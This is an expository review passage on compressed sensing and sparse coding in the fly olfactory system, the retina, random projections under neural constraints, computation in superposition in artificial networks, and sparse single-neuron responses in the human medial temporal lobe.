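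Each of those 230 mixtures contained 25 odorants, and the simulated fly had 24 receptor types. Even a decoder given the identities of the 25 odorants could not in general have calculated their concentrations, because it would have had 24 equations for 25 unknowns. Good discrimination is therefore possible even when a decoder cannot recover the mixtures from linear measurements of this kind. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report finding no evidence that Kenyon cells directly represent an odour's composition. But their model had random connections from the start, so it could hardly have shown the precisely matched wiring that recovery requires.

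The best evidence for recovery comes from recordings in locusts by Shen, Tootoonian and Laurent. As Zhang and Sharpee summarize them, individual Kenyon cells detected a single odorant much better than the neurons that provide their input did, and cells that responded to an odorant often also responded to mixtures containing it. A cell that represents one odorant should behave this way, but a cell with random inputs could too, to some extent, because an odorant that activates it strongly alone will often still activate it in a mixture.

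*Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning* cites anatomical studies of the fly, up to 2020, that describe the inputs to Kenyon cells as unstructured. But connections that matched the receptors' tuning perfectly would also look random from the anatomy alone, because the tuning itself is disordered. The wiring's random appearance is therefore weaker evidence against recovery than it seems. Distinguishing matched wiring from random wiring would require combining a wiring diagram with measurements of receptor tuning, and checking whether the glomeruli that converge on a Kenyon cell respond to the same odorant more often than chance would predict.

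Complete wiring diagrams show that the mushroom body does not connect all its inputs at random. Ganguly, Heckman and colleagues used the FlyWire connectome, a map of the connections in an adult fly's whole brain, to study the 8% of Kenyon cells whose input is mainly visual. Certain types of visual neuron supplied far more of that input than others, and these types were similar in both halves of the brain and in different connectomes. Development can therefore favour some inputs to Kenyon cells over others. The finding doesn't establish that olfactory Kenyon cells select their inputs, and a preference for certain types of neuron is much less specific than having one cell per odorant.

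Expansion can preserve the information that recovery needs. *Network structure within the cerebellar input layer enables lossless sparse encoding* reports that networks with few connections per neuron, and a threshold that adjusts to overall activity, could handle the widest range of inputs while making activity sparse without losing information. Its models also suggest why granule cells have had about four dendrites, the branches that receive input, since fish first appeared.

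In mammals, recovery might take place before the signals reach the cortex. The olfactory bulb, which contains the glomeruli, also has a large population of granule cells that inhibit its output neurons. *Computational algorithms and neural circuitry for compressed sensing in the mammalian main olfactory bulb* describes a model in which these cells compete until a small set of "expert" cells represents the odour. The model network can also learn to represent each component of a mixture separately. If the bulb works this way, the larger population of neurons in the olfactory cortex could instead learn what each smell means.

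## The retina: a bottleneck whose wiring is not random

The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, which carry signals from roughly a hundred times as many light-sensitive cells. *Sparsity and Compressed Coding in Sensory Systems* (Barranca, Kovačič and colleagues, 2014) puts the numbers at about 150 million rods and cones and 1.5 million ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, whose axons form the nerve. This ratio is an average across the retina. Ganglion cells outnumber cones in the fovea, the small area at the centre of gaze, so the compression takes place in the rest of the retina.

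Natural images also have the structure that compressed sensing needs. Written as a sum of waves or wavelets, a typical image has a few large coefficients and many close to zero. With N = 150 million and M = 1.5 million, Donoho and Tanner's formula predicts that L1 minimization can recover roughly 160,000 active coefficients, or about one in 900.

But the wiring of the retina doesn't look like a random projection. Each ganglion cell responds only to light in a small, compact receptive field. Light at the centre of the field excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. Such a field looks much like a small wavelet, so the measurements lack incoherence if images are sparse in wavelets. (If images were sparse only in waves that extend over the whole picture, compact fields would be close to ideal, because a single pixel overlaps equally with every wave.)

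### Efficient coding

An older theory, efficient coding, explains these receptive fields without compressed sensing. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons recode their input to remove redundancy. In a common mathematical version, the M outputs y are weighted sums of the N inputs plus noise, and the best weights maximize the information y carries about the input.

Chang, Weiss and Freeman (2009), in *Informative Sensing*, explain what this implies. If the noise is fixed and the weight vectors are orthonormal, maximizing information means maximizing the entropy of the outputs, which has two parts:

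h(y) = h(ỹ) + ½ ln det Σ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, and ỹ is the outputs rescaled to be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The shape term, h(ỹ), is largest when the outputs have a Gaussian distribution. The variance term, ½ ln det Σ, is largest when the weights project the input onto the M principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which it varies most. If the input is Gaussian, the shape term is always at its maximum, so principal component analysis (PCA) gives the best measurements.

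If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum divided by √2 has a variance of 1.9, and their difference divided by √2 has a variance of 0.1. A single fibre should carry the sum, which accounts for 95% of the total variance. With two fibres and little noise, sending both values at their original strength would waste most of the fibres' range on the sum. For a fixed total output variance, the variance term is largest when all outputs have equal variance, so the retina should amplify the difference and weaken the sum, a step called whitening.

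Power in natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so whitening has to amplify fine detail. But noise dominates at the finest scales, and amplifying it would be pointless. The best filter therefore favours intermediate frequencies, as a centre-surround receptive field does.

The principal components of natural images are waves that span the whole image, and no ganglion cell has a receptive field like that. But rotating the whitened outputs does not change the information they carry. Under Gaussian assumptions, the theory therefore determines what the optic nerve as a whole should transmit, but not the shapes of individual receptive fields. Compact fields are one solution, and they need much shorter connections than fields that span the image.

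In slides from a talk, Olshausen cites recordings by Dan and colleagues (1996) as evidence for whitening in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that receives input from the optic nerve. He also reproduces the abstract of a 2001 paper in which Barlow concluded that his own original hypothesis had overemphasized compression and saving neurons.

### Measurements learned from natural images

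In their 2012 survey, Ganguli and Sompolinsky reconcile efficient coding with compressed sensing by noting that natural images have both strong pairwise correlations and sparse structure. PCA uses only the correlations and random projections only the sparsity, so the best measurements for natural images should use both.

*Learning Compressed Sensing* (Weiss, Chang and Freeman, 2007) shows how much the choice of measurements depends on the signals. Its first example uses signals with exactly one active pixel out of N. The principal components of these signals are single pixels, so measuring M of them finds the active pixel with probability M/N. Two random measurements always recover the signal if there is no noise. With a million pixels, measuring two principal components would succeed two times in a million.

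They then repeated the experiment with 7,200 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from natural images, and the ranking reversed. PCA beat random measurements at both low and high noise. (The decoder only had to pick the right patch out of the 7,200, which is easier than reconstructing a new one.)

They also gave a general reason for the reversal. A random measurement weights all spatial frequencies evenly, but most of the power in natural images is in the lowest few. If the total strength of the weights is fixed, the signal in a random measurement shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows, while the noise stays the same. The signal in a measurement of the lowest frequency does not shrink. They calculated that for a million-pixel image, 500,000 random measurements capture less variance than one principal component. That figure is too high, because they added up the power along only one frequency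 axis and images have two. By the same method in two dimensions, one principal component matches roughly 24,000 random measurements, so the argument still holds.

Weiss and colleagues learned better measurements from examples. They chose the orthonormal weights that make the true signals as probable as possible, given their noisy measurements. Suppose the signals are points on two crossing lines, one horizontal and one vertical, and only one measurement is allowed. PCA measures position along one of the lines, so every point on the other line gives the same value. The learned measurement projects the points onto a slanted line, which gives most of them a distinct value.

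When noise is high, the learned measurements approach the principal components. With sparse signals and no noise, random measurements are optimal if there are enough of them. With sparse signals and substantial noise, the learned weights still involved every pixel but were no longer random. When 16 pixels shared two measurements, the pixels' directions were spaced at roughly equal angles, like the three variables 120 degrees apart in the earlier two-neuron example.

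For 4 by 4 pixel patches of natural images, the learned measurements were almost identical to PCA. This is weak evidence about whole images, because the first two principal components accounted for 99% of the variance in these patches, leaving little room for a method that uses sparsity to improve on PCA.

Chang and colleagues later studied larger images, where sparsity matters more. They divided an image into frequency bands, from coarse to fine. Within a band, the coefficients are sparse and have about the same variance, so the shape term decides which measurements are best. Random mixtures of many sparse coefficients are nearly Gaussian, which makes them close to optimal. Variance falls about fourfold from each band to the next finer one, so coarser bands should get more measurements. But each additional random measurement within a band adds less information, so eventually measuring a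 finer band adds more. The resulting scheme measures the coarsest bands almost completely, mixes coefficients at random in the intermediate bands, and ignores the finest.

They tested this scheme on two standard 256 by 256 pixel photographs, Cameraman and Einstein. They reconstructed each photograph by choosing, from the images that fitted the measurements, the one with the smallest total variation, which is the sum of absolute brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. For Einstein, which is less sparse, the low-frequency cosine coefficients were nearly the best possible measurements. For Cameraman, with 21,000 measurements, these coefficients did worse than purely random measurements when there was no noise, but better once there was enough noise. The banded scheme performed best at most noise levels, though the low-frequency coefficients were sometimes slightly better for Einstein.

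Other comparisons on natural images also favour structured measurements. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (2010) found that PCA generally did much better than random projections on patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Learning improved measurements that started out random, but not enough to match PCA. *Compressed Sensing and Bayesian Experimental Design* found that measuring wavelet coefficients from coarse to fine consistently beat random measurements, and that learned filters did better still. The gains from learning may be small, however. Weiss, in *Compressed Sensing and Natural Image Statistics*, describes the savings over standard imaging methods as "altogether rather modest".

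These results favour coarse measurements for a retina that compresses strongly and has noisy receptors. They don't explain compact receptive fields, because the banded scheme mixes coefficients from all over the image.

### A spiking model of the bottleneck

Barranca and colleagues asked whether spiking neurons could do compressed sensing, since their responses are not simple weighted sums of their inputs. Their model has 10,000 receptors, one for each pixel of a 100 by 100 image, and 1,000 output neurons. They used this tenfold compression instead of the retina's hundredfold because their computing power was limited.

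Each output neuron i has a voltage u_i that follows

τ · du_i/dt = −u_i + g·(B_i1·x_1 + … + B_iN·x_N) + pulses from other output neurons,

where x_j is the brightness at receptor j, B_ij is 1 if receptor j connects to neuron i and 0 otherwise, g is the strength of the input, and τ is 20 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches 1, the neuron fires, sends a pulse to the output neurons it connects to, and returns to 0.

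When a neuron receives a constant drive I well above the threshold, its firing rate r is nearly linear in I, at about (I − ½)/τ. An observer who measures the rate can therefore estimate the drive as τr + ½, subtract the pulses from other output neurons, and obtain the weighted sum of the receptors. For an isolated neuron firing at 100 spikes per second, the estimate is 2.5, close to the exact drive of 2.54. At 20 spikes per second, it is 0.9 instead of 1.09, so the method needs fairly strong input.

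To reconstruct the image, Barranca and colleagues recorded the firing rates for 200 milliseconds and looked for the sparsest set of cosine coefficients consistent with those rates. They state this as L1 minimization but solve it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one coefficient at a time. Decoding this way requires knowing all the connections.

The reconstructions of stripes, dots and flowers were recognizable but grainy, especially near sharp edges. Recording for about 25 milliseconds was enough, since the error hardly fell after that. The error grew roughly in proportion to the variance of noise added to the image. Connections among the output neurons made little difference unless they were strong.

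The number of receptors feeding each output neuron mattered more. With random connections, the error was smallest when this number was about ten, which was also the ratio of receptors to output neurons in the network. With fewer, the network missed too many receptors, and with many more, all the output neurons received nearly the same input. At the best value, each receptor feeds one output neuron on average. Barranca and colleagues overstate this when they say that each receptor almost certainly feeds exactly one. If the connections are independent, about 37% of receptors feed none, and the decoder has to infer those pixels from the rest.

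Even at this best value, the relative error was about 0.35. This is the size of the error divided by the size of the whole image, including its average brightness. The reconstruction was therefore crude, because a uniform grey image with the right average brightness would have an error of about 0.45 if the standard deviation of the original image's pixels was half their mean.

They also tested how much randomness the connections need. They began with output neurons that sampled only a regular grid of receptors, then moved connections one by one to receptors chosen at random from the whole image. The error fell quickly until they had moved about 30% of the connections, then levelled off. This test doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the original grid contained only a quarter of the receptors, so moving connections also let the network sample receptors it couldn't measure before.

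Compact receptive fields reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.19. Barranca and colleagues set the probability of a connection to 0.9 at the centre of each neuron's field and let it fall along a Gaussian curve with a width of two pixels, so each output neuron sampled about 25 receptors. With the same kind of wiring, the network could also follow a sequence of ten images shown for 25 milliseconds each, with an average error of 0.24.

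The model supports compact receptive fields but not specifically centre-surround ones, because it has no inhibition and so its receptive fields have no surround. It also leaves out the different types of ganglion cell and the variation in receptor density across the retina.

### Local clusters in random places

Barranca, Kovačič and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Compressive Sensing of Natural Scenes Using Localized Random Sampling*, studied this kind of sampling without the spiking neurons. Each of their measurements summed pixels around a random position in the image, and the probability of including a pixel fell with its distance from that position. For comparison, they used measurements that included every pixel with equal probability.

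Local sampling gave a more accurate reconstruction of nearly every image in a large set of mostly natural scenes. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, the best settings were a central probability of about 0.92 and a width of about 2.2 pixels, and they hardly changed at 200 by 200. Local sampling also did better when Barranca and colleagues replaced the cosine transform with wavelets or used a different recovery algorithm. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on images being sparse in waves that span the whole picture, the case where compact fields are most incoherent with the sparsity basis.

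Both methods recovered a simple pattern of stripes almost perfectly. The stripes have only a few large frequency components, so random measurements were already good enough. Natural scenes have many more, with most of the power at low frequencies. For these scenes, local sampling recovered the low and moderately high frequencies better than random sampling did. It lost some of the finest detail, which contributes little to the overall error.

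Pairwise correlations can explain most of this. The sum of ten uncorrelated pixels, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 10. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, as neighbouring pixels might, the sum has a variance of 91. Sums of neighbouring pixels therefore carry a stronger signal than sums of distant ones. Weiss and colleagues gave the same reason for preferring low frequencies. Both of Barranca and colleagues' papers compare local sampling with uniformly random sampling, which is a weak baseline for natural images.

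Random projections can be chosen without knowing anything about the signals, but evolution and development can adapt the retina's wiring to the images animals see, just as training adapts an artificial network's weights to its data. Compressing sparse signals does not require random weights, so the retina's orderly wiring does not rule out compressed sensing.

However, orderly wiring also fits a simpler explanation, in which the optic nerve carries about as many coarse variables as it has fibres and the retina discards the rest. A linear decoder could then recover everything the nerve transmits. Chang and colleagues found a sign that sparsity can still help. Given the same low-frequency measurements, their nonlinear decoder reconstructed both photographs better than a linear one did, at every number of measurements they tried. To show that the same is true of the optic nerve, an experimenter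 would have to use ganglion cell recordings to recover details that the best linear decoder misses.

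## Computing on compressed activity without decoding it

Rebuilding all N variables takes at least N neurons in the receiving brain area, which may not need most of the variables. To decide whether a smell means food, or whether two views show the same face, the area needs only a few functions of the variables. It may be able to compute these functions directly from the M compressed activities.

The basic operation is to compare the current signal s with a stored pattern w by computing w·s = w_1·s_1 + … + w_N·s_N. If the compression roughly preserves such sums, so that (Aw)·(As) ≈ w·s, a neuron that receives As can use the M values of Aw as its synaptic weights and respond according to the match without reconstructing s. Classification, regression and the search for the nearest stored example can all work this way.

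William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that this kind of compression is possible. Their lemma guarantees that, for any P points in N dimensions, some linear map into M dimensions changes the squared distance between any two of them by at most a fraction ε. This holds for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that M is at least a constant times (ln P)/ε². A random projection with suitably scaled weights is very likely to be such a map. It also approximately preserves sums like w·s, because w·s is a quarter of the difference between the squared lengths of w + s and w − s.

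The number of original dimensions, N, doesn't appear in the formula, and the points don't have to be sparse. But the guarantee covers only P points, which must be chosen without knowledge of the random weights. Compressed sensing covers infinitely many signals but requires them to be sparse.

### Keeping 20,000 images apart

Ganguli and Sompolinsky's 2012 survey estimates that about 1,000 neurons can preserve the similarities among 20,000 images to within 10%. Without its constant factor, the formula gives ln(20,000)/ε² = 9.9/0.01 = 990, where ε = 0.1 is the allowed error.

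A standard proof supplies the constant. With Gaussian weights, the probability that a given pair's squared distance grows by more than a fraction ε is at most exp(−M(ε²/2 − ε³/3)/2), and the same bound holds for shrinking. There are fewer than P²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair fails is less than P² times this bound. It falls below 1, which guarantees that a good projection exists, when

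M ≥ 4 ln P / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For 20,000 images and ε = 0.1, this gives about 8,500 dimensions.

The proof does not overestimate the number of neurons needed by much. With 1,000 neurons, the squared distance between two images typically changes by about 4.5%, so about 2.5% of the 200 million pairs, or 5 million, change by more than 10%. It takes about 7,000 neurons to reduce the expected number of such pairs to one. The survey's figure looks better if the 10% applies to the distance itself, not its square. Then fewer than 2,000 pairs change by more than 10% with 1,000 neurons, and probably none do with 2,000.

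A template can also pick out a single variable. If w is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, the comparison returns s_j plus interference from the other active variables. Suppose K variables have the value 1 and the rest are 0. In a random code, the interference behaves like Gaussian noise with variance K/M, and the largest of N such values is about √(2 ln N · K/M). A threshold at one half separates active from silent variables if this stays below one half, which requires

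M > 8K ln N.

For 10,000 variables with 100 active, one-step reading needs about 7,400 neurons, compared with 570 for L1 minimization. But one-step reading requires no settling time, and a brain area can use it to read only the variables it needs.

### Few synapses, one sign per neuron

The usual random projections are hard to build from neurons. Most weights in these projections are nonzero, while a neuron contacts at most a few thousand others. The columns also mix positive and negative weights, but nearly every neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as Dale's principle. In *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Compression with Neuroscience-Based Constraints*, Allen-Zhu, Gelashvili and colleagues (2014) asked whether the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma still holds under both restrictions.

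Excitatory weights alone cannot compress activity much while roughly preserving its length. Consider a signal in which all N variables equal 1, so its squared length is N. After compression, its squared length is the sum of the columns' squared lengths, which is about N, plus the overlaps between all pairs of different columns. If no weight is negative, no overlap is negative, so the overlaps cannot cancel. To preserve length, they must add up to only a small fraction of N, which means that most neurons must take nearly all their input from one variable. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that for typical settings M must be at least N/2.

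In their solution, each input neuron contacts c randomly chosen output neurons with equal strength, and a coin toss decides whether all its contacts excite or inhibit, so about half the input neurons are inhibitory. This preserves any given signal's length to within a fraction ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if M is of order log²(1/δ)/ε² and c is of order log(1/δ)/ε. Without the restrictions, M only has to be of order log(1/δ)/ε².

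The extra logarithm arises because all of an input neuron's connections share one random sign, so the errors at the output neurons it contacts are correlated. In an ordinary random projection, these errors are nearly independent and average out. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that no projection with one sign per column can do much better when the code must cover many signals. If δ is one in a million, the extra factor is about 14, ignoring constants.

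The number of contacts is realistic. Since c grows as √M, a bundle of a million fibres would need on the order of 1,000 contacts per input neuron. The share of inhibitory neurons is less realistic, because most cortical neurons are excitatory.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 3,000 inputs and between 10 and 1,280 outputs. They compressed 1,000 random signals and measured the distortion, excluding the worst tenth. Quadrupling the number of outputs roughly halved the distortion, with or without the sign restriction, and the restricted matrices did only slightly worse. The simulation is weak evidence for the worst-case guarantee because random signals don't include the hardest cases.

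The restriction increases the required number of neurons, M, by more if the projection must preserve the length of every signal with K active variables. M then has to grow roughly as K² log(N/K)/ε², instead of K log(N/K)/ε². Preserving these lengths is sufficient but not necessary for L1 minimization to succeed, so the bound doesn't rule out recovery with fewer neurons.

### A compressed list of probabilities

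A population of neurons can also compress probabilities. If n features can each be present or absent, there are N = 2^n possible states, and a full description of what an animal believes would assign a probability to each. Ten features give 1,024 states, and thirty give more than a billion. But if the animal's senses have narrowed the possibilities, only a few states have much probability, so the list of probabilities is sparse.

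Pitkow (2012), in *Compressive neural representation of sparse, high-dimensional probabilities*, proposed that neurons could carry this list in compressed form. One network moves at random among the states and visits each as often as its probability dictates. Its n neurons, each with activity +1 or −1, send their output to M perceptrons. A perceptron takes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. Its average output over time is

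y_i = Σ_x A_i(x)·p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state x and A_i(x) is the perceptron's response to that state. This again has the form of a measurement matrix applied to a sparse list. If K states have appreciable probability, M must be of order K log(N/K). Since log N is proportional to n, the number of perceptrons grows only in proportion to the number of features.

The neurons' responses must be nonlinear, but they don't need a sharp threshold. For example, two features could always be equal, taking the values (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) with probability one half each, or always be opposite, taking the values (+1, −1) or (−1, +1) with the same probabilities. Each feature averages 0 in both cases, so neurons that only take weighted sums have the same average activity in both. A perceptron that outputs +1 when both features are +1, and −1 otherwise, averages 0 when the features are equal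 and −1 when they are opposite.

Pitkow's simulations set all thresholds to zero, so each perceptron always gives opposite responses to a state and its mirror image. The perceptrons therefore record only the difference in probability between the two. Real neurons with varied thresholds would not have this limitation.

In one simulation, a network of ten neurons produced 1,000 samples, and 50 perceptrons compressed them. Nonnegative L1 minimization accurately recovered the probabilities of the likely states from the perceptrons' averages. The recovered values added up to over 90% of the true total. With enough perceptrons, the remaining error came from the limited number of samples. That limit could matter to an animal, because collecting 1,000 independent samples at one every 10 milliseconds would take ten seconds.

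Pitkow aimed to compute with the averages themselves and used recovery only to check that they contained the information. Finding the probability of some features regardless of the others, called marginalization, only requires adding up probabilities, so in principle another layer of weighted sums can do it. Taking new evidence into account is harder because it means multiplying each state's probability by how well that state explains the evidence, and no perceptron represents the probability of a single state.

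Pitkow argued that such computations should still be feasible because similar distributions have similar compressed forms. He illustrated this with 100 patterns that were shifted copies of one another. In each of 1,000 trials, he flipped 35% of the elements of a randomly chosen pattern. An observer who sees the noisy result can assign a probability to each of the 100 originals. The resulting lists of probabilities formed a ring when a standard method arranged them by similarity, and the ring remained after ten perceptrons had compressed the lists. The demonstration supports using the lemma for probabilities, but it doesn't include a circuit that combines evidence.

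### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

In an artificial network, a layer that receives compressed features often has to compute new ones and pass them on in compressed form. By 2022, toy models had shown that trained networks can store more features than they have neurons, but those models did little computing. Nir Shavit, who had worked on the sign-restricted projections, and Micah Adler gave lower and upper bounds on the number of neurons and parameters needed to compute on compressed features in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024).

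In the main task, a network receives N features that are each on or off and must produce G new features, each the logical AND of a particular pair. In a simpler task, it only has to reorder the N features. In each task, the architecture stays fixed, and only the parameters depend on the chosen pairs or order.

The lower bound comes from counting the possible orders. Each order requires a different setting of the parameters, or the network would treat two orders alike. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A single M by M matrix with eight bits per weight can hold that many bits only if M is at least about 1,520. By the earlier estimate, about 220 neurons are enough to store the same million features when two are active. For a billion features, reordering needs at least about 60,000 neurons, while about 330 are enough for storage.

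In general, computing G ANDs requires on the order of G log G bits of parameters. If a network has a fixed number of M by M layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, M must be at least on the order of √(G log G). M neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of M²/log M features. Storing G features takes only on the order of log G neurons if few are active at once. Adler and Shavit call this difference between computing and storing features an exponential gap.

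The bound still holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that, for the ANDs, this means a fraction of the inputs in which one of the listed pairs is active. If most inputs activated none of these pairs, a network that always answered "no" would usually be right. The bound applies to architectures that must handle every list or order, not to any particular list or order. For example, one possible order leaves all features in place, which takes no computation.

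A counting argument rules out small networks, and Adler and Shavit's construction shows how the extra neurons are used. It assigns each feature a random set of about log N of the M neurons, and the average activity of that set gives the feature's value. An active feature reads as 1 or slightly more, while a silent one reads as about K·(log N)/M on average, because its set overlaps with those of the K active features.

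To reorder the features, the next layer has to write each one onto the set of neurons that belongs to its new position. Each neuron in that layer belongs to about N(log N)/M sets, so it adds up that many readings, nearly all from silent features. The errors add up to about

N(log N)/M × K(log N)/M = K·N·(log N)²/M².

A threshold can remove this error only if the error is well below one half, so with K fixed, M must be of order √N·log N. An area that reads one feature has to tolerate only that feature's error, but a neuron that helps write a new compressed code accumulates errors from many features. Thresholding every reading before writing the new code would prevent this accumulation, but it would require one neuron per feature.

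To compute ANDs of pairs of inputs, the construction gives each output its own random set of neurons and sends both inputs to that set. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the result is negative, so apart from interference, it is active only when both inputs are. This works well for inputs that appear in few pairs. Adler and Shavit separately handle inputs that appear in more than G^(1/4) pairs, giving each one a reusable set of neurons. The construction needs on the order of √G·log G neurons and G·log²G parameters, close to the lower bounds. Its answers are exact, so errors don't accumulate across layers.

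This method assumes at most two active inputs. With K active inputs, the resources it needs grow by a further factor of order K·2^K·log N, which rules out cases like a complex smell with 40 odorants.

### All pairs at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that seems to beat the lower bound. It makes the ANDs of all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of features available at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a pair gives the AND of that pair. Other active features sometimes switch these neurons on, but if the input is sparse, this happens too rarely to distort the average much.

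If the inputs are not compressed, the required width grows only as log⁸N/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed in any reading. (This result is asymptotic. For a million features and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.5 trillion with base-2 logarithms, which is more than the number of pairs of features.) If the inputs are compressed, the width grows as √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's lower bound for the same number of ANDs would be more than 0.7N.

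The results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Computing the AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute. Each AND also has its own readout, and the layer doesn't write the answers into a new compressed code that contains only the features the next layer needs.

Hänni and colleagues also studied deep networks that carry out long series of logical steps. Small errors would grow from layer to layer, so they added layers between steps to reduce the errors. The readings have to stay close to 0 or 1, because a threshold can separate "on" from "off" even when the gap between them is too small for the next layer to compute an AND. With this correction, a network of width M can imitate a logical circuit about M^1.5 features wide, for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

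Adler and Shavit's limit is nearly M², and theorists disagree about why the exponents differ. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) suggests the reason lies in the interface between stages, where Adler and Shavit apply thresholds and Hänni and colleagues use approximate linear readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that exact readings can't be the whole explanation, because a threshold also turns an approximate reading into an exact answer whenever the error is below one half. The guarantees also cover different numbers of active features and different depths.

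*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many neurons a stored random code needs just for ANDs to be read from it, with a separate threshold unit for each pair of features. For a million features with ten active, its leading-order formulas give between about 1,370 and 2,580 neurons for all 500 billion pairs. The number depends partly on where the threshold is set. The expected value is 2 for a pair with both features active and 1 for a pair with one active. Pairs with both active are rare, so the code needs fewer neurons if the threshold is closer to 2 than to 1. The number also depends on whether the expected number of errors has to vanish or only the probability of making any. One silent feature with unusually strong interference can cause errors in many pairs at once, so a few bad cases can keep the expected number high even when nearly all cases have no errors.

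When K is very small compared with N, the four combinations of these choices need 16, 8, 4 and 2 times K ln N neurons. The 8 is for a threshold halfway between 1 and 2 when the only requirement is that the probability of any error vanishes. This matches the earlier estimate for reading the features themselves, so computing the AND takes no more neurons to leading order. The extra neurons in Adler and Shavit's networks are needed to write the answers back into a narrow code.

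Brains have room for separate threshold units wherever a pathway widens again after a narrow stage, as the fly's olfactory pathway does at the Kenyon cells. Adler and Shavit's limit on width assumes that every stage is narrow, so it doesn't apply to such a pathway. Their limit on parameters still applies, but it is easy to meet because a million new features would require only tens of bits per feature, which a few synapses could hold.

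### What training produces

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. Adler and Shavit cite later experiments by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit in which small networks, trained in the ordinary way on ANDs, learned the same routing of inputs to sets of neurons specific to each output. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy version of the all-pairs task, whereas the circuits in both theoretical papers are sparse.

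A dispute over a simpler task shows how easily such experiments can mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts that Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to replace negative values with zero in each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the target output also mixed the features together slightly, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing.

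Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, also removed the mixing, but they changed how training penalized errors. The network again learned 50 features and ignored the other 50 when trained on squared errors, but it learned all 100 about equally well when errors were raised to the fourth power. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The fourth-power error was about 28 times as high when the network ignored half the features.

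The penalty matters because fourth powers weight large errors more heavily than squares do. Suppose a network can either ignore 50 of 100 features, with an error of 1 on each of those 50, or handle all 100 with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 50 and 64, which favours ignoring half. The fourth powers add up to 50 and 41, which favours sharing the neurons. So a network may be able to compute with more features than neurons and still not learn to do so, even when the features are sparse.

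Conversely, a network can contain readable features that it never learned. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable readout can recover the AND of every pair of sparse features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√M. An experimenter who can read such a combination from a layer's activity therefore still has to show that later stages use it.

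## Recordings: do real neurons carry more variables than there are neurons?

If a decoder could read more separate variables from a group of neurons than there are neurons in the group, that would be evidence that the code is compressed and not just distributed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* measures superposition in artificial networks in a similar way, by counting the features a decoder can read per dimension.

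The variables also have to be able to vary independently, and a successful decoder doesn't show that they can. If an animal faces 24 conditions, there are 2^24, or nearly 17 million, ways to sort them into two groups. If the neurons respond distinctively enough to each condition, a weighted sum of their activities can make any of these splits, so a few hundred neurons would appear to carry millions of yes-or-no variables. These variables aren't independent, because knowing which of the 24 conditions the animal faces fixes the value of all of them.

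Experimenters also limit what they can find by choosing what to vary. A task that varies three things can reveal at most three variables, even if the neurons carry more. To show that 200 recorded neurons carry more than 200 variables, an experimenter would have to vary more than 200 things independently, with only a few present at a time.

Recording only a fraction of the cells can cause the opposite error. Suppose a brain area has 10,000 neurons and carries 10,000 variables in a randomly rotated local code, so it compresses nothing. An experimenter records 600 of the neurons while 100 variables are active. By Donoho and Tanner's formula, about 570 measurements are enough, so L1 minimization could recover all 10,000 variables from the 600 recorded cells. The result would look like superposition, but only because the electrodes missed most of the neurons. A convincing count has to include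 every neuron that carries the variables, which is realistic only for very small circuits or narrow pathways.

### Neurons that respond to one person or place

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can then record single neurons while the patients look at pictures. Many of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is essential for memory. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, neurons there respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures. One hippocampal neuron fired 45% of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge, and the rest in response to 11 other pictures or between trials. When neurons responded to a person, researchers could tell from the firing who the person was, but generally not which photograph of that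 person the patient was seeing.

*The Value of Failure in Science* notes that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, whose recordings made these neurons famous, does not believe they are grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that each stand for only one thing. Some science writers thought they were. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimates that a neuron in this region responds to about 0.54% of the things a person can recognize. If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, that is roughly 50 to 150 objects per neuron. So a neuron that responds to only one picture in a session probably also responds to dozens of things the patient was not shown.

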